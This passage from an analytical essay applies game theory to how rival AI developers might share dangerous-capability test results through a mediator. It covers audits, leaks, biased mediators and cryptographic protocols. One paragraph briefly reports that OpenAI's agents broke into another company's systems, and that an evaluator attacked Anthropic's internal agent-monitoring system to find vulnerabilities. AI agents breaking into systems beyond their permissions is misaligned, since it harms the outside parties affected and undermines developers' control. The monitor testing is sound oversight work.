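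Audits need to be tougher when models are similar. If results are correlated, *pF* must be at least *m* − 3(1 − *r*). When *r* is 0.8 and *m* is 2, the minimum is 1.4, almost three times the minimum for independent results.

The body could save effort by auditing only developers that report an alarm and then ship anyway. A developer that lies about an alarm but obeys the advice to wait gets a payoff of 0, so no penalty is needed to deter it. A developer with a real alarm waits, so it isn't audited and doesn't risk a penalty if an auditor fails to reproduce its result. In practice, however, developers release models after an alarm once they have added safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. The auditor would then have to find out whether the alarm was false or the developer had dealt with the danger.

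Concealment needs a different audit, because the auditor has to look for an alarm that the developer says doesn't exist. Without an audit, a developer reports an alarm only if its loss from reporting, *c*, is at most *h*/2, where *h* is its loss if its rival ships despite the alarm. If an audit catches concealment with probability *q* and the penalty is *G*, that limit rises to *h*/2 + *qG*. A small chance of a small penalty is enough when reporting only means some paperwork, but if the developer fears a ruinous lawsuit, the penalty has to be ruinous too, or the audits very thorough.

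In some settings, the chance of detection can deter lying without a fine. *Lies and consequences* models a sender and a receiver whose interests partly align. If the sender lies, the receiver has a known probability of getting a signal. Full honesty can be an equilibrium even if that probability is small. Competing developers' interests are less aligned, but a developer that expects to report many times would also have to consider how rivals would treat its later reports if they caught it lying.

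An auditor can most easily catch a developer concealing an alarming result by finding that result in the developer's own records. The developer can defeat such an audit by not running the test.

### Whether to test at all

Mandatory disclosure can discourage testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied sellers that can test their products more easily than consumers can, and concluded that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, consumers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding a bad result. The seller can't prove that it hasn't tested, so it may as well test and disclose. When disclosure is mandatory, a law-abiding seller that discloses nothing can't have tested, so consumers treat its product as average.

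In the running example with *m* = 1, a developer that doesn't test has an expected payoff of at most 0. If it ships without pooling, it expects to lose 2.25, because half the time the model it ships is dangerous. Even if the pooling body counts it as clear and it follows the advice, its expected gains and losses cancel out. The table leaves out the cost of the test and any harm from a rival's accident.

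| Arrangement | Payoff without testing | Payoff with testing | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Honest pooling, reporting is free | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Honest pooling, every alarm must be disclosed at cost *c* | 0 | 0.75 − *c*/2 | 0.75 − *c*/2 |

Pooling triples the value of testing, from 0.25 to 0.75, because a developer needs its own result to make good use of its rival's. Mandatory disclosure reduces that value by *c*/2, because half of all tests lead to an alarm and reporting an alarm lowers the developer's payoff by *c*. If *c* is above 1, testing is worth less than it was without pooling. Making disclosure voluntary might not help, because any positive *c* would then lead developers to conceal their alarms unless a rival's mistake would hurt them enough. If everyone conceals, testing is again worth only 0.25, so mandatory disclosure gives developers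 more reason to test as long as *c* is below 1.

The incentive to test is weaker when alarms are rare. Suppose nine in ten results are clear and alarms need proof, so nobody can fake one. A developer that skips the test and is counted as clear expects a payoff of 2.16 from following the advice. Testing raises this to 2.43, or a little less with reporting costs, so the developer would skip any test that cost more than 0.27. If the body could forbid developers from shipping untested models, skipping the test would yield 0 and testing would be worth 2.43. A body that can only give advice could still refuse to tell an untested developer anything about its rival. The developer would then ship anyway and expect 1.91, which makes testing worth 0.52.

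Treating an untested model as an alarm would give developers a new way to lie, even though it seems cautious. A developer with a secret clear result could claim not to have tested, stop its rival and ship alone, without faking any evidence. It would be safer for the body to advise the untested developer to wait and the rival to act on its own result. At *m* = 2, a developer that falsely claimed not to have tested would then get at most 1, less than the 1.5 it gets from honesty.

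Legal scholars have viewed mandatory disclosure more favourably under particular assumptions. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, recount Shavell's 1994 finding that mandatory disclosure gives sellers the ideal incentive to investigate if buyers and sellers start with the same knowledge. The result fails if the seller already knows more. A developer that has trained a model and used it in-house for weeks knows a good deal about it before the formal evaluation begins, and might skip the tests it expects to go badly.

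A developer could also test its model only lightly. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who secretly chooses how to investigate and then has limited scope to misreport what it finds. In one example, there is initially a 25% chance that the news is good. The sender receives a payoff of 1 if the receiver's estimate of that chance reaches 40% and 3 if it reaches 80%, and it can obtain proof that the chance is at least 50%. If the receiver could watch the investigation, the sender would choose one that sometimes raised the estimate to 80%, and its expected payoff would be about 0.94. In secret, the sender would be tempted to use an easier test that produced the same proof more often. The receiver foresees this and takes the proof to mean a 50% chance and no more, so the sender's expected payoff falls to 0.5.

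If the sender could also obtain proof of a 90% chance, its expected payoff would rise to 0.83. Developers could therefore benefit from a demanding standard for clear results, because competitors and customers would assume that anyone who met a lax standard had barely met it. Developers may not adopt a demanding standard if the choice is left to them. *Test Design* concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard.

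### Common protocols

The most direct way to stop developers from choosing easy tests is to have them all run the same ones. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) proposes methods for outside evaluators, and governments are working on common practice too. In July 2026, AISI reported that an international network for AI measurement had met in Seoul to continue outlining best practice. The STREAM standard covers how developers should report chemical and biological benchmark results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses it to check what three model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included or left out.

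A common protocol would make developers' results comparable, so a mediator would know what "clear" meant from any of them. But it wouldn't show that a developer had followed the protocol or tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. A flaw in the shared test would also affect everyone's results at once, making them more alike. A rival's clear result would therefore be less reassuring, and a rule that didn't require proof of alarms would tolerate a smaller market advantage.

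Developers could keep some diversity by running their own tests as well, but then they could choose which results to mention. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that commits to a public experiment and can then run more in private. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could benefit from reporting them selectively, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the public one. Competitors would likewise discount a developer's result on the agreed test because the developer might be withholding other results. A pooling body would therefore need to know about every test a developer ran, and it could ask developers to register tests before running them.

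### Evaluators inside the company

Someone working inside the company could check such a register. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that independent evaluators should have the same sort of access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its employees, usually in its offices. An evaluator with that access could see whether a test was run, whether the developer made a serious attempt at it, and whether the result matched the report. The evaluator could also confirm that a developer claiming to have no result really had none, which would make it much harder to hide an alarming result by claiming that the test was never run.

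Developers have tried the approach twice, on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

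Neither exercise checked dangerous-capability results. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to start with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and whether models are aligned, meaning roughly that they behave as intended. A pooling body would need evaluators with a wider brief and probably more biologists.

Who controls the evaluations would also matter. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that the leading companies largely control what is assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what becomes public. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract may be reluctant to report concealment, which would lower the chance of catching it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators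 whose pay doesn't depend on their findings, several evaluation organisations in each company, and protection against retaliation.

### Hardware proof of a score

A developer may be unwilling to show evaluators its model, and evaluators may be unwilling to show the developer their test questions. Schnabl and colleagues address this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator can't look into. The developer loads its encrypted model, and the evaluator loads an encrypted test. The environment runs the test and produces a signed statement that links the score to digital fingerprints of the model and the test. Anyone can check the signature in a public log without seeing the model or the questions. Users can later verify that they are using the model that got that score.

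So far, this works only for small models. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 per second at $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The researchers expect better hardware to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times, but the secure systems they considered can't yet spread a model over several processors, as the largest models require. Users must also trust the hardware's manufacturer. Purely mathematical proofs don't require this trust, but they are orders of magnitude slower.

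The signed statement proves that a given model got a given score on a given test. It would stop a developer from inventing a score or testing one model and releasing another. It wouldn't show that the test was good, that the score reflected the model's full ability, or that the developer had no stronger model in-house. It is therefore more useful for confirming a report that a model has a dangerous capability than a report that it doesn't. Even when a report says the capability is present, the body would have to check that the fingerprint belonged to the model the developer planned to release and not to one it had trained specially to show the capability.

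### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

Verified results improve safety only if developers respond to them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked at 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these findings (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

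Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluator, so the true response rate could be much higher. But a mediator limited to public information could not tell either. Governments applied little pressure. Of 211 adverse findings the study tracked, 40 led to some documented uptake in policy, and only one case involved binding action.

In the running example, developers follow the mediator's advice only because it benefits them. If advice based on a rival's alarm were as easy to ignore in public as these findings have been, the mediator would need a way to check whether developers had followed it. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer publish a plan stating which of the evaluators' recommendations it will adopt, report on its progress, and take serious unresolved concerns to its board or a similar oversight body.

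## What the mediator must be trusted to do

Evidence and audits let a mediator check on developers, but developers also have to trust the mediator. The inequalities that define a communication equilibrium cover only the developers' incentives to misbehave, on the assumption that the mediator does exactly what it announced. A real pooling body would have staff who could gossip, make mistakes or change their minds. The theory requires six things of them.

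| Duty | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Keep each report secret | A developer can send a false alarm and still learn its rival's result |
| Apply the announced rule | The advice becomes less informative, so honesty earns less |
| Draw at random without bias | The favoured developer stops obeying, and the other may leave |
| Deliver each recommendation privately | Developers that see the whole draw refuse some of the advice |
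| Keep the rule fixed once reports arrive | A developer can't predict what an honest report will lead to |
| Have no stake in the outcome | Developers suspect that the advice serves the mediator's own aims |

Not every rule requires all of these duties. The rule for A and B always gives both developers the same advice, so the mediator could publish that advice without telling either of them anything new. Private delivery matters for rules such as the random draw.

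### When reports leak

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells how Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for one of his poems. Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price, and the publisher was supposed to make an offer without knowing it. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that.

A pooling body has to keep a similar secret, but only from a developer that reports an alarm, because a developer that reports no alarm can infer its rival's report from the body's advice.

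Suppose A has a clear result, sends a false alarm, and has a probability *q* of learning B's report before it acts. If it learns the report, it gets (3 + *m*)/2 on average, as in the open exchange. If it doesn't, it ships anyway and gets *m* on average. With a market advantage *m* of 1, the false alarm yields 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, while honesty yields 1.5 with or without leaks. In general, honesty does at least as well as long as *q* is at most (3 − 2*m*)/(3 − *m*).

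| Market advantage *m* | Payoff from honesty | Payoff from a false alarm | Highest tolerable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 + 1.25*q* | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 + *q* | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 + 0.8*q* | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 0.75*q* | 0 |

Leaks do more damage when the models are similar. If B's result is clear 80% of the time when A's is clear, and *m* is 0.5, honesty yields 2.4 and a false alarm yields 2.3 + 0.5*q*. The highest tolerable *q* is then 0.2 instead of 0.8.

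These limits assume that the leak comes after A has reported. If A sees B's report first, A can lie without risk, as in the open exchange, so even a rare leak of this kind gives A a reason to lie. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, study this problem in auctions, where "faster" bidders may see what "slower" ones do before acting themselves. They call a mechanism leakage-proof if it has an equilibrium in which nobody uses leaked information. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, is leakage-proof, but a first-price auction may not be, because a bidder that sees a low rival bid can win by bidding slightly more.

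The auctioneer can solve this problem by choosing a better rule, but the two developers can't. Once A knows that both results are clear, it will ship, and it gains *m* if B waits. It will therefore send whichever report makes B more likely to wait. A will report honestly only if an alarm is no more likely than a clear report to make B wait, and then reporting alarms is pointless. The body would have to prevent the leak, for instance by collecting sealed reports and opening them together after a deadline.

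Some seemingly good practices would leak results. If both developers reported alarms, the body might want to introduce their safety teams so they could work on the danger together. But a developer could then send a false alarm and learn its rival's result from whether the body made an introduction. This is equivalent to a *q* of 1. The body could avoid the problem by making introductions only after both developers had settled their release plans, or by requiring proof of alarms.

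A leak to journalists, customers or regulators weakens a different incentive, the incentive to report a real alarm. If such a leak has probability *ℓ* and would cause the developer a loss of *L*, reporting is worthwhile only if *ℓL* is at most *h*/2, where *h* is the developer's loss if its rival ships despite the alarm. With *L* = 5 and *h* = 0.5, the probability of a leak can be at most 5%.

Even a mediator that never leaks results can reveal through its advice that a rival developer is alarmed. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) warns that a mechanism can fail if its designer ignores that participants may dislike what an outcome reveals about them. It also suggests that people may value privacy more when they have something to hide. If so, a developer could arouse suspicion by asking for unusually strong confidentiality.

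More members would make some of this easier. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012) studies a mechanism that, like a pooling body, can only recommend actions, and that needs many participants to get the incentives right. A body with hundreds of members could let each report have only a slight effect on the advice given to others, so lying would achieve little. This wouldn't work with a handful of leading developers, because a single alarming report has to be able to stop all of them.

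### Mistakes and biased draws

A mediator might also apply its rule carelessly, and the effect on honesty depends on which mistake it makes. Suppose that, with probability *e*, it tells both developers to ship when it should tell them to wait. With *m* = 1, an honest developer with a clear result then expects 1.5 − *e*, because it sometimes ships when its rival has an alarm. A developer with a clear result that falsely reports an alarm and then ships expects 1 − *e*/2, because the mediator sometimes fails to stop the rival. Honesty is better for every *e* below 1, so missed alarms, though dangerous, don't give developers a reason to lie.

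The mediator may be too cautious and, with probability *e*, tell both developers to wait after two clear reports. An honest developer's payoff then falls to 1.5(1 − *e*), while a developer that raises a false alarm still gets 1. Once *e* exceeds 1/3, or 1/15 if *m* is 1.4, a developer does better by raising a false alarm than by reporting honestly.

*Communication Equilibria and Bounded Rationality* (Vellodi, 2010) models mediators that process reports imperfectly. Some confuse different reports, and others use different odds for different players. Vellodi proves that the two defects are equivalent in the model. In one example, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so they can't both gain on average. Yet if the mediator's odds for the two players differ by ε, each can expect to gain ε/2. Something similar could happen if a pooling body gave each developer its own case team and the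 teams read the same reports differently. Both developers might be pleased with the advice even though it couldn't be right for both, so members' satisfaction would be poor evidence that the body worked.

If the mediator biases a random draw towards one developer, that developer may stop following its advice. The fair draw for deciding who releases first gives equal chances to "both wait", "only A ships" and "only B ships". Suppose the mediator raises the chance of "only A ships" to 1/2 and cuts that of "only B ships" to 1/6. When A is told to wait, B is now twice as likely to be waiting as shipping, and A expects about 4.67 whether it obeys or not. With any more bias, A would ship against the advice. B would still obey, but it expects only 4.17 from the biased draw, compared with 4.67 if both developers randomised independently, so it would do better to leave. These effects arise only if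 the developers know about the bias.

### Breaking the rule without getting caught

Developers may well not know whether the mediator has broken its rules, because they see so little of what it does. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study auctioneers who speak to each bidder privately. They call a departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. In a second-price auction, a bidder who offers $100 and has to pay $99 can't tell whether anyone else really offered $99. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't cheat in this way. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe departure from them.

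By this standard, the mediator can safely tell both A and B to wait after two clear reports, because each will assume that the other reported an alarm. Favouring one developer is less safe because the rule always gives both the same advice. If A is told to wait and then sees B launch, A knows that either the mediator broke the rule or B ignored the advice, though it can't tell which. So needless caution is easier to hide than favouritism, and it is also the mistake that gives developers a reason to lie.

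With more than two developers, a mediator could report a dangerous result that no developer submitted. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes an auctioneer that passes sealed bids between buyers and adds a bid from a buyer who doesn't exist. The trick fails if buyers send their bids over a public channel, where everyone sees the same messages. A pooling body could get some of the same protection by publishing a coded receipt for every report, which would show how many reports it had received but not their contents.

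Developers could also look for patterns in the mediator's suggestions over time. *Learning When to Take Advice* (2012) presents a statistical test that players in a repeated game can use to determine, with high probability, whether a mediator's suggestions form a correlated equilibrium. But leading developers may not produce enough results for such tests to be very useful. In the running example, a developer that reports clear should hear "ship" half the time. If a needlessly cautious mediator said "ship" only a third of the time, the developer would need about 50 clear results to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest mediator. At five clear results a year, that would take ten years.

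### A mediator with aims of its own

A mediator that cares only about safety has an obvious motive for needless caution. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, makes a similar argument about diplomats. A mediator that only wants to prevent war will tell each side that the other is determined to fight, whether or not this is true, because a side that believes it will make concessions. Neither side therefore has reason to believe it. In Kydd's model, advice to hold back is credible only if it comes from a mediator that shares the listener's interests to some extent. In 1982, Argentina's military ruler dismissed an American warning that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, although the warning was true. In 1999, Russia, which sympathised with Serbia, told its president to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. (Kydd acknowledges that others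 doubt the threat was important.)

If the argument carries over, a developer would be more likely to believe advice to wait from a body close to the industry than from a government safety agency. The public might trust an industry body less for the same reason.

Kydd's mediator has its own sources and can say whatever it likes, whereas the mediator in the running example commits to a rule. Kydd considers mediators that commit to a rule unrealistic in international relations, because they must sometimes let a conflict happen after hearing enough to prevent it. A mediator that wants to maximise the developers' combined payoff doesn't face this difficulty with the rule for A and B, because the rule already selects the best pair of actions for every pair of reports. A mediator that gave more weight to the public could still be tempted to break the rule.

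Other theorists find that a biased mediator can still be effective. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, finds that when an expert advises a decision-maker through an intermediary, there is always some intermediary with its own interests that serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one would. Salamanca (2022), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, finds that the direction of the bias doesn't affect how to design the mediation if, among other conditions, the conflict is mild enough. According to *Biased Mediation*, parties accept a biased mediator as long as the bias isn't too strong, and such a mediator can promote peace as effectively as an unbiased one. Developers might therefore be able to work with a biased mediator, particularly if they know the direction of its bias.

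Self-interest is more of a problem when the mediator also has private information. *Informed communication equilibrium* (Koessler and Skreta, 2026) studies an interested party that chooses the rule after learning something the others don't know. Whatever that party has learned, the rule must then give it at least what it could get without communication, under some belief the others might hold about it. In one example, someone promotes a new technology to three potential adopters and privately learns which of two situations holds. The promoter can expect a payoff of 0.75 by committing to a rule beforehand, but only 0.25, the same as with no communication, by choosing one afterwards, because in one of the two situations the promoter would rather have said nothing. A government agency that wrote a pooling body's rule while holding secret intelligence about the developers would be in a similar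 position.

### Reporting to more than one body

Developers could report to several bodies, such as an industry group and a government institute. A body that would work if it were the only one can fail when there is a second. Suppose both bodies use the rule for A and B, and a developer that receives conflicting advice follows the more cautious advice. A has a clear result, which it reports truthfully to the first body, but it sends a false alarm to the second. A learns what B reported from the first body's advice, and the second body's advice keeps B out of the market. A can therefore lie as profitably as in an open exchange, and it gains by lying however small *m* is.

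B could take conflicting advice as a sign that A had deliberately given the bodies different reports, and release its model anyway. But A might have run a new test between its two reports and found a dangerous capability, in which case B would be ignoring a real warning.

The standard revelation principle also doesn't cover every possibility when several designers deal with the same privately informed participants. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that each designer can achieve more if it privately tells different participants different things about how it will respond to their reports. In one example, two designers want to coordinate their decisions with what the participants know. The first designer gives each participant a signal that is meaningless alone but reveals that designer's decision when combined with the others' signals. The participants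 pass these signals to the second designer, which can then choose a matching decision. Designers that only announce their rules and collect reports can't achieve this, however detailed the reports are.

Attar and colleagues restore the principle by having each participant tell every designer its private information and all the signals it has received from the other designers. An AI developer would similarly have to tell each pooling body its test results and what the other bodies had advised, which those other bodies might want to keep private. The result may not carry over exactly, because the designers in the model make the decisions themselves, whereas pooling bodies would only give advice.

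A simpler remedy would be for the bodies to compare the reports they receive, which would expose a developer that told them different things. But reports could still leak from more places. If two bodies leak independently and *m* is 1, *q* can be at most about 0.29 for each, compared with 0.5 for a single body.

Reports may also pass through intermediaries before reaching the mediator. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (2015) studies intermediaries that report on behalf of others and may alter what they pass on, so a rule has to give both the intermediaries and those they represent a reason to be honest. A national institute that forwarded results to an international body would be such an intermediary, and a developer's legal department might be one too.

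### What the mediator can do without

The mediator doesn't need to test models, punish anyone or know more than the developers do. Dai and Merotto's mediator has no information of its own and uses neither payments nor punishments. Casella and colleagues' mediator also has no money to offer and no enforcement power.

A mediator that can verify alarms can tolerate a larger market advantage, but extra information also gives it more ways to cheat. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025), the auctioneer has a private cost, so bidders can't be sure the minimum price follows the rules. A mediator that ran its own secret tests could similarly find an excuse for almost any advice.

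Casella and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to prefer a mediator with a published procedure. Weak players told the truth less often to human mediators, who had no announced rule, than to a computer that did. The gap was 21 percentage points when half the players were strong and 17 when a third were. The rule may explain only part of this gap, because the human mediators also differed from the computer in other ways.

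### Governance for each duty

Software could do most of the mediator's work. The mediator could publish its rule, run it as a program, and log every report and recommendation. Once the developers had acted, an outside auditor could run the logged reports through the published rule and check that the advice matched. The auditor would need only one case to detect needless caution that a developer might take years to notice. If the rule used random draws, the mediator could generate the numbers before any reports arrived and leave a sealed copy with the auditor. Canetti and colleagues show that cryptographic proofs can confirm, without disclosing the rule, that an organiser followed it and drew from it faithfully.

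The body could keep the rule fixed by applying any amendment only to reports not yet submitted. Staff would be under the most pressure to break this commitment if a report was so alarming that they felt obliged to warn a government. The rule could state when they would do this, which would let developers know the risk but make them less willing to report alarming results. If staff improvised instead, developers would have to assume that any future report might also go to a government.

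Funding and staffing affect the mediator's stake in the outcome. Contributions fixed for several years would stop a member from threatening to withhold money after unwelcome advice. The mediator could bar its staff from holding shares in AI companies and from joining a member for some time after they leave. It shouldn't judge staff by how many releases they delay, since that would reward needless caution.

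Secrecy is easier to keep if few people see the reports. At *m* = 1.4, the mediator can tolerate a 12.5% chance of a leak before developers act. If each person who sees the reports has an independent 2% chance of leaking, six people keep the risk just under that limit, and a seventh raises it to 13.2%. This is another reason to audit after the developers have acted, when a leak can no longer help a liar. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers already share some safety information, needs safeguards for the same reason.

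No internal precaution would protect the reports from a court order. The body would need legal privilege, which prevents courts from demanding certain communications. Privilege would make reporting an alarm less risky for developers, but people harmed by a model might lose access to a record of what its developer knew. Lawmakers could limit this loss by protecting only the report to the body and leaving the developer's own test logs available to the courts.

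## Replacing the mediator with authenticated messages between developers

Good governance can make a mediator more trustworthy, but developers might prefer not to have one at all. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how several parties can compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other or anyone else. If developers could run the mediator's rule this way, there would be no staff who could leak their reports or depart from the rule. Whether this is possible depends mainly on how many developers take part and how many of them might collude.

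### What it means to replace a mediator

The theory compares three games: the original game, the game with a mediator, and the cheap-talk extension, in which developers exchange messages only with each other before they act. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018) say that cheap talk implements a mediator's equilibrium if an equilibrium of the cheap-talk extension leads to the same actions with the same probabilities for every combination of types. For A and B, that means both ship after two clear results and both wait otherwise.

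The conversation must also be an equilibrium, which is harder to achieve. The open exchange is not one, because a developer that lies about its own result still learns its rival's. To match the mediator, the conversation must give each developer only its own advice.

Secure multiparty computation is a family of methods for replacing a mediator with messages between the parties. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) explains the standard definition of security, which imagines a world with an incorruptible outsider. Everyone gives the outsider their input and gets back only their own output. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm than it could in that world, where it can choose only what to submit.

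The imaginary outsider in secure computation does the same job as the mediator, so developers are just as free to submit false reports. The rule still has to make honest reporting worthwhile. In the two-developer example, it does so only while the market advantage, *m*, is at most 1.5, and replacing the mediator with a perfect protocol would not raise that limit.

A secure protocol must also prevent anyone from basing their input on someone else's. Keeping inputs secret is not enough to ensure this. Lindell and Pinkas point out that with some encryption schemes, a bidder can turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into a valid encrypted bid of $101 without reading it. The protocol would likewise need to prevent developers from basing their reports on one another's encrypted reports.

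### Four developers add up their alarms

Suppose four developers, A to D, agree to all ship if nobody has an alarm and all wait otherwise. Each developer writes down 0 for a clear result or 1 for an alarm, then splits that number into four random digits, called shares, whose sum ends in the original number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. In the table, only B has an alarm.

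| Developer | Its number | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Last digit of the sum | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each developer adds up the shares it holds and announces the last digit. The announcements are 7, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 11, so the total ends in 1 and there is one alarm. The shares alone don't show whose alarm it is. A, C and D hold three of B's shares, 8, 5 and 6. These fit an alarm if B kept a 2 and a clear result if B kept a 1.

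The total number of alarms hides who has one but still reveals too much. Suppose that a developer that ships gains 3 if all four results are clear and loses at least 3 otherwise, that having the market to itself adds 1, and that results are independent and equally likely to be clear or an alarm. If A has a clear result, the chance that the other three are also clear is 1/8, so honesty gains it 0.375 on average. If A falsely reported an alarm to a mediator, it would only be told to wait. Shipping anyway would then lose it at least 1.25 on average, so it would do better to wait and get 0.

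With a published total, A can falsely enter a 1 and then subtract it from the total. If the total is 1, A knows that nobody else has an alarm. The other three wait, and A ships alone and gets 4. If the total is higher, A waits. This strategy yields 0.5 on average, which is more than A gets by reporting honestly. The liar learns exactly what the mediator withheld, so lying is better for A whenever the market advantage is positive, as it is in an open exchange.

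The developers should therefore compute only whether there is any alarm. A developer that has entered an alarm already knows the answer is yes, so it learns nothing from the result. Lindell and Pinkas treat the choice of what to compute as separate from how to compute it securely. Even a perfectly secure protocol would leave developers with a reason to lie if it computed the wrong quantity.

### From a total to a yes or no

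To find out whether there is any alarm, the developers can swap the digits, so that 1 means clear and 0 means an alarm, and multiply the four numbers. The product is 1 if everyone is clear and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying is harder than adding. A sum splits neatly into parts that each developer can work out alone, but a product includes terms that combine one developer's share with another's. Leroy (2025), in *Secure multi-party computation*, a lecture at the Collège de France, describes a solution that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Suppose that the developers hold shares of two secret numbers, *a* and *b*. They also prepare shares of two random numbers, *u* and *v*, and of their product, *w*. They then publish *a* + *u* and *b* + *v*, which give nothing away because *u* and *v* are random, and use the identity

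*ab* = *w* + (*a* + *u*)*b* − (*b* + *v*)*u*

If *a* and *b* are both 1, *u* is 2 and *v* is 3, then *w* is 6, the published numbers are 3 and 4, and the right-hand side is 6 + 3 − 8 = 1. The formula only adds secret numbers together or multiplies them by published ones, so each developer can calculate its share of the answer alone. Three of these multiplications combine the numbers from all four developers, who then reveal only their shares of the final product.

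The developers can create the random numbers together in advance or get them from an outsider, who would never see any evaluation results. A dishonest party could supply a *w* that isn't the product of *u* and *v*, but the developers can detect this with high probability by checking each set of numbers against a second set, which they then discard.

### The advantage of speaking last

Another weakness of simple shares that add up to a secret is that, as Leroy notes, nobody can detect a wrong one. In the table, suppose D announces last. It has heard 7, 3 and 0 and knows its own digit is 1, so it knows the true total before it announces. If it announces 0 instead, the total becomes 0 and the other three believe everyone is clear.

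D gains more by waiting to see whether a lie would be useful than by sending an ordinary false alarm. It enters its clear result honestly and works out the true total before announcing its own digit. If there is an alarm, it announces its real digit and waits like everyone else. If all four results are clear, it adds 1 to its digit, and the others wait while it ships. The same trick works on the product, since the last developer to reveal its share can turn a 1 into a 0.

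The remedy is to make the shares redundant. In a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, a developer hides its number as the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each participant another point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but one point alone reveals nothing about the number if the arithmetic wraps around, as it did with the last digits. If the number is 1 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the four participants get the heights 4, 7, 10 and 13. If D then claims to have 12, the other three points still line up, so everyone can see that D's point is wrong and carry on without it.

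Three participants couldn't do this. If one of them altered its point, the three points would no longer line up, but any of the participants might have cheated. Leroy explains that, in general, honest participants can detect cheating if fewer than half of the group cheat, but can identify the cheaters and finish the computation only if fewer than a third do.

### How many developers it takes

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Halpern (2008) distinguishes two problems that can arise in a larger group: up to *k* players may deviate together for their own benefit, and up to *t* others may behave unpredictably because of malice, faulty software or motives that nobody foresaw. An arrangement can withstand one but not the other. For example, suppose that everyone at a negotiating table gets 2 if they all stay, but if anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who remain get 0. No coalition gains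 by leaving, but a single player who leaves anyway reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern showed in 2006 that *n* players can replace a mediator by talking to each other, and withstand both kinds of trouble, if *n* is greater than 3*k* + 3*t*. Above this threshold, the players don't need to know each other's payoffs to run the protocol, and the conversation ends within a fixed time. Smaller groups need further assumptions. The table uses Abraham and colleagues' thresholds to give the minimum group size in three cases.

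| Further assumption | Condition | One deviator (*k* = 1, *t* = 0) | Two colluding (*k* = 2, *t* = 0) | One deviator, one faulty (*k* = 1, *t* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| A punishment, with known payoffs | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Broadcast | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cryptography | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | *n* > *k* + *t* | 2 | 3 | 3 |

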